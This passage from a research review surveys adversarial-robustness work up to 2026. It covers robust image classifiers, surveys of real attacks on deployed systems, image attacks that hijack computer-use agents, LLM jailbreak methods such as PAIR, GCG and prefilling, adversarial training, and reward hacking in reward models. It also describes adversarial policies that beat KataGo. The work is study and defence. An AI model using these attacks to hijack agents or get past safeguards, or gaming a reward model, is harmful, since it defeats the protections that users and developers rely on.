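Some defenders also expected training inside the ball to make networks learn more useful features, which would help outside the ball and even without an attacker. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary networks rely on faint patterns invisible to people, which gave a reason to expect this. Salman and others, including Mądry, reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better than ordinary ones as a starting point for other image tasks.

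Robust networks also resemble human vision in some respects. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers designed images to control the internal responses of adversarially trained networks. The images had corresponding effects on people's judgements and on the activity of neurons in monkeys, and recent work found that robust networks gave stronger control of neurons than ordinary ones did. When MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were designed to make an ordinary network and a robust one disagree, people tended to agree with the robust one.

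Reznik and colleagues then tested whether robust networks' category boundaries match people's. They used four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with an l∞ limit of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, a program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two classified the picture differently, each with high confidence, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The program made 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

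On pictures made to divide one network from another, each of the four networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because the two networks in each pair disagree about every picture made for them. Whenever one matches a person's choice, the other does not, so the average for the four has to be about 50%. One network could still have scored higher than the rest, but none was clearly closer to people than the others.

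A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training has evidently not made networks categorise pictures as people do. These comparisons included only robust networks, 21 in all, so they do not contradict the earlier evidence that robust networks are closer to people than ordinary ones are.

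### The benchmark in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. These are the best listed results, in percentages, as of July 2026.

| Images and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
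|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.28 | 95.51 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 classes, and robust accuracy on them is far lower. The last two columns differ partly because the best ordinary models use better designs or more data. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (at the l∞ limit) and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

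In 2017 Mądry's network scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The error rate under attack has since fallen by a little more than half. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so it may not include later progress. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) still described the problem as unsolved even on toy datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Much of the improvement came from larger networks and far more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much more of each would help. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula whose simplest form, for synthetic images of perfect quality, is

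L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Increasing both shrinks the first two terms but leaves E unchanged. They used the fit to choose more efficient combinations, and their best network reached 73.71%, a record at the time. They trained it on 300 million distinct synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 training set. The model at the top of the CIFAR-10 list in 2026 has the same basic design, with a step added after training.

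The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To reach human performance by scaling alone, a developer would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹. This prediction extrapolates nearly a billionfold beyond the data and assumes that training methods stay the same, so it is better evidence that the existing method is inefficient than that human performance is unattainable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger models also generally do better under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

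Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human performance at 90.46%. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, and added the average number that their three raters got right among the rest. No attacker had designed the images to fool people, so the estimate is weak evidence of how robust human vision is to attacks aimed at it.

Excluding the 727 images that no longer fitted their labels raises the network's score to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Faulty images therefore explain why people do not score 100%, but not why the network trails them.

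### What slow progress implies

After more than a decade, the best listed CIFAR-10 classifier still fails under tiny perturbations on about a quarter of test images, even though ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered images right. By the necessary-condition argument, reliability over all content-preserving changes must be at least as far off, apart from the small correction for faulty images. The test would have been less informative if general improvements in image recognition had solved it, but CLIP's failure under white-box attack, despite its gains on natural shift, shows that they did not. In this sense, the slow progress supports the defenders' diagnosis that high average accuracy hides a serious weakness.

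Later work counts against the expectation that the norm ball would be a stepping stone. Goodfellow had hoped for a simple solution, perhaps a Bayesian network that tracks its own uncertainty. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing, because the best defences instead directly optimised robustness within the norm ball. The leading methods of 2024 still did this, with much more data. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models.

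A hard problem can be a good testbed if attempts at it produce knowledge that is useful elsewhere. Work on how to evaluate defences has met that standard best, largely through defences that failed. Smoothing produced a real guarantee, but for a set of changes that few users would have chosen. Robust networks give the least support to the idea that work on small perturbations leads to wider reliability, since even modest gains in robust accuracy have required much more training data and have brought uneven benefits outside the lp ball.

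## What attackers of deployed systems have done, 2016–2026

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers seldom need small perturbations, reasoning mainly from attackers' incentives. Researchers have since interviewed companies about attacks, searched incident databases and examined inputs that got past filters in use. Most of this evidence supports their argument, but small perturbations have more plausible uses now than they did in 2018.

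### What companies reported

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Asked which attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and 6 chose theft of the model. Only 2 chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples on physical objects. One security analyst was mainly worried about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

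These answers measure how much the organisations worried about each attack, not how often it happened. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and people are unlikely to rank a threat highly if they know little about it. Siva Kumar and colleagues also suggested that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations did not make cars or drones.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent an AI system. About 17% had, but many of them described data breaches or stolen computing power, or gave no details. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two were poisoning, and in one of those, workers who felt threatened by automation sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other three were evasion, in which an input makes a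 trained model err. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted they were deliberate.

Limited access may partly explain the small number of attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% let outsiders both submit inputs and obtain the model, which a white-box attack requires. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that do not require the model.

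Black-box attacks usually require many queries. Of eleven published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000. Among practitioners, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries and 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, but about 29% allowed at least 100, and roughly half of those set no limit. Limited access is therefore an obstacle, but a sizeable minority of systems were open to such attacks. The 2022 survey still found no clear case of one.

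### Phishing pages and spam

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined attackers' inputs directly, whereas surveys can only record what practitioners notice. A security company provided data from a deep-learning detector that it used to find phishing websites, which imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades. They saw no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

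They also described how Facebook detects spam. Its system has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system does not respond immediately, so spammers may not learn which of their actions gave them away. Most black-box attacks in the research literature, by contrast, assume the attacker gets an answer to every query.

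In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, which gave them a good reason to use algorithms. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that time matters more to attackers than queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money.

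A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found some possible exceptions. It tested seven detectors that compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands, using 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, and reviewed 6,000 pages that the detectors had missed. For the four detectors that match logos, visible changes, such as a missing or recoloured logo, accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. The logos on the remaining missed pages closely resembled the real ones.

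Ji and colleagues suggested that phishers might have designed some of these close copies to fool detectors. Of 206 close copies that one detector, Phishpedia, missed, 190 scored between 0.6 and the detector's similarity threshold of 0.83. This is weak evidence of intent, because any missed logo scores below the threshold, and resizing or compressing an image can also lower its score. Many of the visible changes may also have been unintentional. The most common visible change that Phishpedia missed was an outdated logo, which a phisher could have copied from an old page.

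Ji and colleagues themselves also altered the logos of 110 popular brands and placed pages showing the altered logos at misspelled web addresses, as phishers do. The table shows the percentage of these pages that two detectors flagged.

| Logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9 | 67.7 |
| Small adversarial perturbation, average of five methods | 21.0 | 58.7 |
| Removed | 0.8 | 11.4 |

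Removing the logo defeated both detectors much more often than perturbing it. A page without a logo may convince fewer victims, and a perturbation tuned to one detector might work better than these did. Still, a phisher has little reason to try perturbation first, since it is harder.

### Incident records up to 2026

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. The database had since grown to 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

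Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The review excluded attacks carried out without an algorithm, so the selection favoured technical methods. Even so, several of the eight were academic experiments. In two others, outsiders found a way past a commercial product and told the company. In one of these, they took text from an antivirus program's list of harmless software and added it to malicious files, which the program then accepted. The malware still ran, and the change did not have to be small.

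Only one of the eight was clearly a crime for money. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic synthetic videos) to pass a government tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They needed to look like particular people, so they made new footage of them, which no norm ball around an existing picture describes.

The most recent accounts agree with the earlier ones but add little data. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (September 2026) wrote that documented incidents were still relatively few. They also wrote that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to inputs optimised against a model, a claim they based on work by Apruzzese, Grosse and their colleagues from several years earlier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks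 on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, also relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known intruder has used gradients.

The lack of recorded incidents is less convincing because victims cannot easily recognise this kind of attack. A company that sees a wrong label often cannot tell whether an attacker caused it, particularly if the change was invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers might compute gradients, and called for forensic methods to detect it. The phishing data are better evidence than the incident databases because the researchers examined the pages directly. But the data cover only one kind of crime, in which visible changes work well.

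### Demonstrations on physical objects

The best-known physical attacks were made by researchers in laboratories, not for gain. In 2016, one group printed patterned glasses that made face-recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. A year later, another group used stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign. In a third case, one of Raff and colleagues' eight, researchers stuck a printed patch on a hat to prevent face recognition.

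The changes were not small by the measures most defence papers used. Suppose a patch covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and changes every value there by half its range. The l2 size of the change is 0.5 × √7,526, or about 43. The usual l∞ limit for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an l2 size of at most 6.1, about a seventh of that. The patch's largest single change is also about 32 times the l∞ limit. The patch might count as small only under l0, because it leaves 95% of the picture unchanged.

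Researchers made the patterns conspicuous because changes in viewing distance and lighting can easily wipe out a faint pattern in a camera image. Printing and scanning similarly weakened the patterns in the ballot experiments.

Conspicuous patterns have other disadvantages. Raff and colleagues noted that the hat patch worked much less well on other face-recognition models, and that any human observer can see that the wearer has something to hide. Gilmer and colleagues listed simpler alternatives to the stop-sign attack, such as knocking the sign down. These demonstrations are good evidence that models can fail in the physical world, but they do not show that criminals find such failures useful.

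### Advertisements and ad-blockers

By 2021 Carlini, one of the main defenders of the standard lp-norm rules, was also urging researchers to look at real systems. In a talk on attacks that matter, he discussed malware and ad-blocking as real targets (Carlini, 2021). For malware, he wrote in his slides that "Lp perturbations don't matter". Ad-blocking is closer to the standard rules because the advertiser starts with a fixed image.

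Tramèr and colleagues explained in their 2018 work on ad-blockers that a publisher can often evade an ordinary blocker by disguising the web page's code. This is simpler than altering the picture and leaves the advertisement looking exactly the same. It does not work against a blocker that examines the page as it appears on the screen. Small perturbations therefore become attractive only when these newer blockers are common enough to cost advertisers money.

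Tramèr and colleagues also fooled detectors by perturbing the small logos that mark content as advertising, without changing the advertisement itself. An advertiser wants these logos to look normal, though a slightly different design might work just as well.

They also showed that a malicious user could post a perturbed picture on Facebook that makes the blocker hide another person's post. This attacker can start from any picture, so the perturbation doesn't have to be invisible, though invisibility makes the picture less likely to arouse suspicion. The researchers carried out all these attacks as demonstrations, which are not evidence that advertisers have done the same.

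### Altered artwork

Many people have used small perturbations to protect artwork from image generators, which can learn to imitate an artist's style from examples found online. Several tools, the best known being Glaze, add a small adversarial perturbation to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a generator trained on the picture learns the style badly. Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that popular tools of this kind had millions of downloads.

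Here the artist is the attacker and has a strong reason to keep the change small, because the artist wants people to see the picture as it was made. But the change does not have to be invisible. *My Art My Choice* (2023) describes a tool that lets artists accept a more visible change for stronger protection. Simpler methods, such as keeping work offline, are unattractive because the artist would lose the audience too.

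Unlike the attacker in the standard rules, an artist has to publish the picture without knowing which model someone will later train on it, or what that person will do to the picture beforehand. Hönig and colleagues found that low-effort methods, such as enlarging the image with ordinary software, could get around the protections. They confirmed this with a user study and concluded that all existing protections were easy to bypass.

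This case contradicts the 2018 finding that nobody had a compelling need for subtle changes. But it does little to justify research on defences, because people who want to defeat the perturbation already have easy ways to do so. The millions of downloads show demand for such protection, but they do not show that it works.

### Images shown to AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have also tested perturbed images on models that take in pictures and respond in text. An attack can do more harm when such a model controls a computer. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and carries out a task by clicking and typing, so an image on the screen could lead it to take a harmful action.

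*MIP against Agent* (2025) keeps the standard l∞ limit but gives the attacker a more realistic position. The attacker controls only one part of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post, so the perturbation δ must be zero everywhere else and satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε inside that region. The attacker aims to make the agent produce a complete set of malicious instructions, which is much harder than causing a wrong label.

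In *AgentHijack* (2026), the attacker controls an image on a web page that the agent may visit while doing a harmless task for its user. An attack counts as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a configuration file changed or a service stopped. This test is stricter than checking the model's answer, because the model might give a harmful instruction that the software fails to carry out.

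Attackers seldom need the changes to a picture to be invisible in these attacks, though it helps. A strange-looking picture on social media might attract complaints, and a user watching the agent might stop it. If the agent works alone on a page the attacker wrote, there may be nobody to see the picture. The attacker can also choose the picture, so these attacks are closer to what Gilmer and colleagues called a non-suspicious input than to a random test image with a faint pattern added.

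Access to the model is a bigger constraint. In its main experiments, *AgentHijack* attacked each model with images designed using that same model. An attacker can do this if the model's weights are public. If a company keeps them secret, the attacker needs an image designed on another model that also works on this one. A simpler option is to put malicious instructions in the text of a web page or document, which requires no access to the model. Pustozerova and colleagues list several security flaws that researchers have catalogued in commercial agents, and report that incidents involving agents are increasing.

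Better defences against malicious text would make image attacks more attractive, much as visual ad-blockers would give advertisers more reason to alter their advertisements. An attacker could also design one image and use it against many agents. These are good reasons to test agents against small perturbations now, but they are not evidence that such attacks have already happened.

### How the 2018 argument has aged

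The record supports Gilmer and colleagues most clearly on attacks made for gain. The documented phishers, spammers and fraudsters used visible changes, new content or weaknesses outside the model, and researchers have found no confirmed crime that depended on a small lp-bounded perturbation. The record gives less support to the statement that nobody could find a compelling use for such a perturbation. Artists already use them, and advertisers, people who tamper with ballots and attackers of agents have plausible uses for them.

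The consequences of a successful attack have changed too. Raff and colleagues made a break-even calculation like Goodfellow's, but allowed a successful attack to cost more than an ordinary error. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Suppose every attack defeats the ordinary model, and attacks do not reduce the robust model's accuracy at all. If training costs nothing extra, the robust model is the better choice when attackers send more than a share

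p = z / (k(A − z) + z)

of the inputs. Take an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and a loss of 7.6 points, the average that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10. If all errors cost the same, attackers must send more than 8% of the inputs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the share falls to about 0.9%, and at a hundred times it is below 0.1%.

These assumptions favour the robust model, since even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on about a quarter of images under attack. As in Goodfellow's formula, p includes only attacks that the defence can stop. For a phishing filter, p is probably close to zero, however much harm each success does, because phishers can remove the logo instead of altering it. For an agent with access to private files, k could be very large, so even rare attacks might justify some loss of accuracy.

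Raff and colleagues recommended robust models in some settings, including banks, governments and antivirus programs that attackers can buy and take apart. But a malware detector would have to withstand large changes as well as small ones.

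## What carried over to language models and game-playing systems, 2022–2026

Researchers who defended the study of small perturbations expected its lessons to help with systems beyond image classifiers. Large language models (LLMs), which write text in reply to a prompt, became the main test of that expectation. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first posted in February 2025, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argued that the field was now in a worse position. They wrote that even robustness to lp-bounded perturbations remains "largely unsolved", and that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr had earlier broken many of the image defences.

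Their main example was the jailbreak, an input that makes an LLM produce content its developer trained it to refuse. It is harder to judge whether a jailbreak has produced harmful output than whether an image classifier has given the wrong label, because harm has no formal definition and people without expert knowledge can struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers therefore often use another LLM as the judge. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can then score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

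Rando and colleagues wanted each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. They accepted ill-defined problems in work on real vulnerabilities if the potential harm was clear. For work aimed at scientific understanding, they recommended narrow, formal sub-problems and gave lp-bounded perturbations as an example to follow.

Rando and colleagues also reported opposing views. One is that the field is now working on real security problems, which are naturally messier than the toy problem it used to study. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accepted that this may be true on average, but saw little improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful text under some attack.

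Rando and colleagues argued for studying formal sub-problems, which let researchers find out whether a defence works. But a decade of work on small perturbations, also a formal problem, produced only modest gains in robustness, and a formal problem for text could stay unsolved for just as long. Rando and colleagues acknowledged this, and replied that researchers who cannot solve the narrow problem have little hope of solving the broad one.

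### Why text has no obvious norm ball

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by 8/255, as they could a pixel value. A single swap can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so limiting the number of swaps does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

The norm ball also loses its main purpose. For an image x with label y, the goal was

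f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε was there to keep y correct. If h equals 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other, the goal for an LLM is

h(f(x)) = 0 for every prompt x.

A working recipe for explosives is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so the prompt has no label to preserve. Limiting how much an attacker can change the prompt would only rule out real attacks.

Some researchers think language models are easier to defend than image classifiers, because they only have to avoid certain outputs and never have to recognise what an input shows. Rando and colleagues answered that people can express forbidden knowledge in many ways, and can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Attackers may also alter the model, for example by training it further. This would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone can train one to be wrong, but an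 LLM damaged by the extra training may still give attackers the information they want.

Researchers can still choose to study a bounded text problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, limited the number of tokens an attacker may change, which is an l0 limit. They applied randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues had used on images, to detectors that flag harmful requests. The smoothed detector replaces tokens at random to make many altered copies z of a request x, and averages the verdicts f(z):

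g(x) = Σ p(z | x) f(z).

To certify this average, they looked for the worst detector that would give the same g(x) on the original request. If an attacker changes x to x′, that detector flags mainly the copies that are much less likely under x′ than under x. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, solved by packing the items with the highest ratio of value to weight first. In the proof for images, the corresponding worst case is a half-space.

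The guarantee covered changes to 2.02 tokens on average for a detector based on GPT-4o. In a setting where the attacker could change only tokens added to the end of a request, it covered 6.41 tokens for a detector based on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. These guarantees are proven, but an attacker who can write any prompt can change far more than they cover. With a larger limit, the detector's correct answer could itself change, just as the correct digit changed in norm balls that were too large. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a 20-token ending is long enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

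### Training on perturbed embeddings

Before an LLM processes a token v, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, E(v). These numbers can change by small amounts and have gradients, so the methods developed for images apply to them directly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to adapt the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues. Their attacker replaces each embedding E(vᵢ) with

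E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε,

and ε is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. In ten gradient steps, the attacker searches for the changes that make a chosen harmful answer ŷ most likely. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′).

The first term makes a refusal y more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. In the third term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is a helpful answer. Without this term, the model might learn to refuse everything.

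The argument that robustness to small lp-norm perturbations is necessary for image robustness assumed that an attacker could make any change within the lp ball. That assumption fails for perturbations of a language model's token embeddings. Someone who types a prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens, and most points in the ball do not correspond to any token, so a failure there may not match any possible prompt. The ball also leaves out most prompts, so robustness inside it does not prove that the model is safe. Only experiments can show whether training against these perturbations helps.

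Training with perturbations made models more robust in experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters this way and tested them on attacks made of real text. PAIR, an attack that uses another LLM to rewrite a request, succeeded 10% of the time against one of these models and 40% of the time against a comparable model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on harmful strings of real tokens. R2D2 also needed at least 299 times as much computation. The perturbations were responsible for the gain, since robustness did not improve when Xhonneux and colleagues repeated one version of their training without them.

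These tests used only 40 harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding perturbations and robustness to one text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches what a correlation that strong would give with just four data points. Their models also tended to refuse commands phrased like the training data but answer the same requests when asked politely.

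Perturbing embeddings can be a real attack on open models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) pointed out that someone who runs a model on their own computer can change its embeddings directly. But such an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small and could retrain the model instead.

### Perturbing a model's internal activations

Another group moved the perturbation deeper into the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part f, which turns an input into internal activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an output. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input, giving g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations:

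min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

The aim was to prepare the model for failures that its developers had not foreseen, and nobody expected attackers to change its activations directly. Activations represent more abstract concepts than pixels or tokens do, so a small change to them might trigger a harmful behaviour without anyone finding the input that causes it. Casper and colleagues credited earlier posts by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. Christiano had also helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest.

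On ImageNet, they tested 18 attacks left out of training, taken from an expanded version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. Latent training improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack by 68% more than input training did. Most networks trained on lp-bounded input perturbations became *less* robust to these attacks. On a text-classification task, the advantage of latent training shrank to about 1%. They also tried to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Latent training worked better than embedding training on one set of text data and worse on another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened a backdoor.

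Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose perturbations to elicit specific harmful answers. They added l2-bounded perturbations at four layers and also perturbed the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it. AutoPrompt and GCG search for strings of tokens to add to a request, and the last attack combines GCG with a long list of examples.

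| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many examples with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Extra refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement on four of the five attacks, though it made PAIR more successful. Adding perturbations then lowered the success rates of all five, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower, because the automatic grader sometimes counted harmless answers as successful attacks. But Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that still worked.

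Later tests were less encouraging. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers held conversations with defended models, including one with latent training, and jailbroke them far more often than six automated attacks combined.

Two years later, in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) wrote that adversarially trained models still failed when someone translated a request or put it in the past tense. They attributed this to the dataset. Training minimises the worst loss in a small region around each prompt, but the dataset contains few of the ways people might ask for the same thing, so better attacks within each region do not fill the gaps between regions. Hu and colleagues used a second language model to generate varied prompts that would lead to a given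 harmful answer, then applied embedding perturbations to those prompts. They reported that this made models considerably more robust than earlier methods did.

They also set ε to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps, which kept the min-max objective of 2017 but removed the norm ball. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model to explain why perturbing embeddings can protect against prompts made of real tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still justifies perturbing embeddings on the grounds that it takes less computation.

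### Models that score text

Some language models produce a score instead of an answer, which makes failure much easier to define because no one has to decide whether the text is harmful. A search engine may use such a model to rank passages, and a developer may use a reward model to score an LLM's answers during training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) counted most attacks as successful if an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer outscored a better one.

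One study compared training on l2-bounded embedding perturbations with training on spelling changes, token swaps and inserted sentences. Each method alone often failed to protect against other attacks. For instance, training on perturbed embeddings did not prepare a model well for inserted text. Combining methods gave stronger protection, sometimes even outperforming a single method against the attack it targeted, and also improved performance on ordinary text.

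Reward models need this robustness even when nobody is attacking them, because an LLM in training may find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues found that their combined training reduced reward hacking and led to better-aligned LLMs. This is close to what defenders of the testbed had hoped for, since training against deliberate attacks made a system more reliable without an attacker. But small perturbations were only one part of the training, and most of the other parts changed actual text.

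### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go provide a test of worst-case reliability with no norm limit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They cited adversarial examples in image classifiers as their inspiration, but their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

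Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned to exploit KataGo's particular mistakes. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

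KataGo chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary was a weak player overall and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

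Another team had made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who can force an opponent's move has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Gilmer and colleagues had made the same kind of argument against the example of the faintly altered stop sign.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer network playing with 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer.

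| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on selected positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on selected positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries used new versions of the ring trick, which beginners can easily learn to avoid. The 91% result came from a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But defending against known attacks was much easier than defending against new ones.

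The results strongly support the claim that excellent average performance can hide serious failures, but they weaken the case for norm balls. The rules of Go define which moves are allowed and who has won, so Tseng and colleagues could measure robustness by how much computation an attacker needs and whether the program makes losing blunders that a person would not. Norm balls gave image researchers similarly clear rules, but other well-defined tasks can also provide them.

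### Inherited methods and older security lessons

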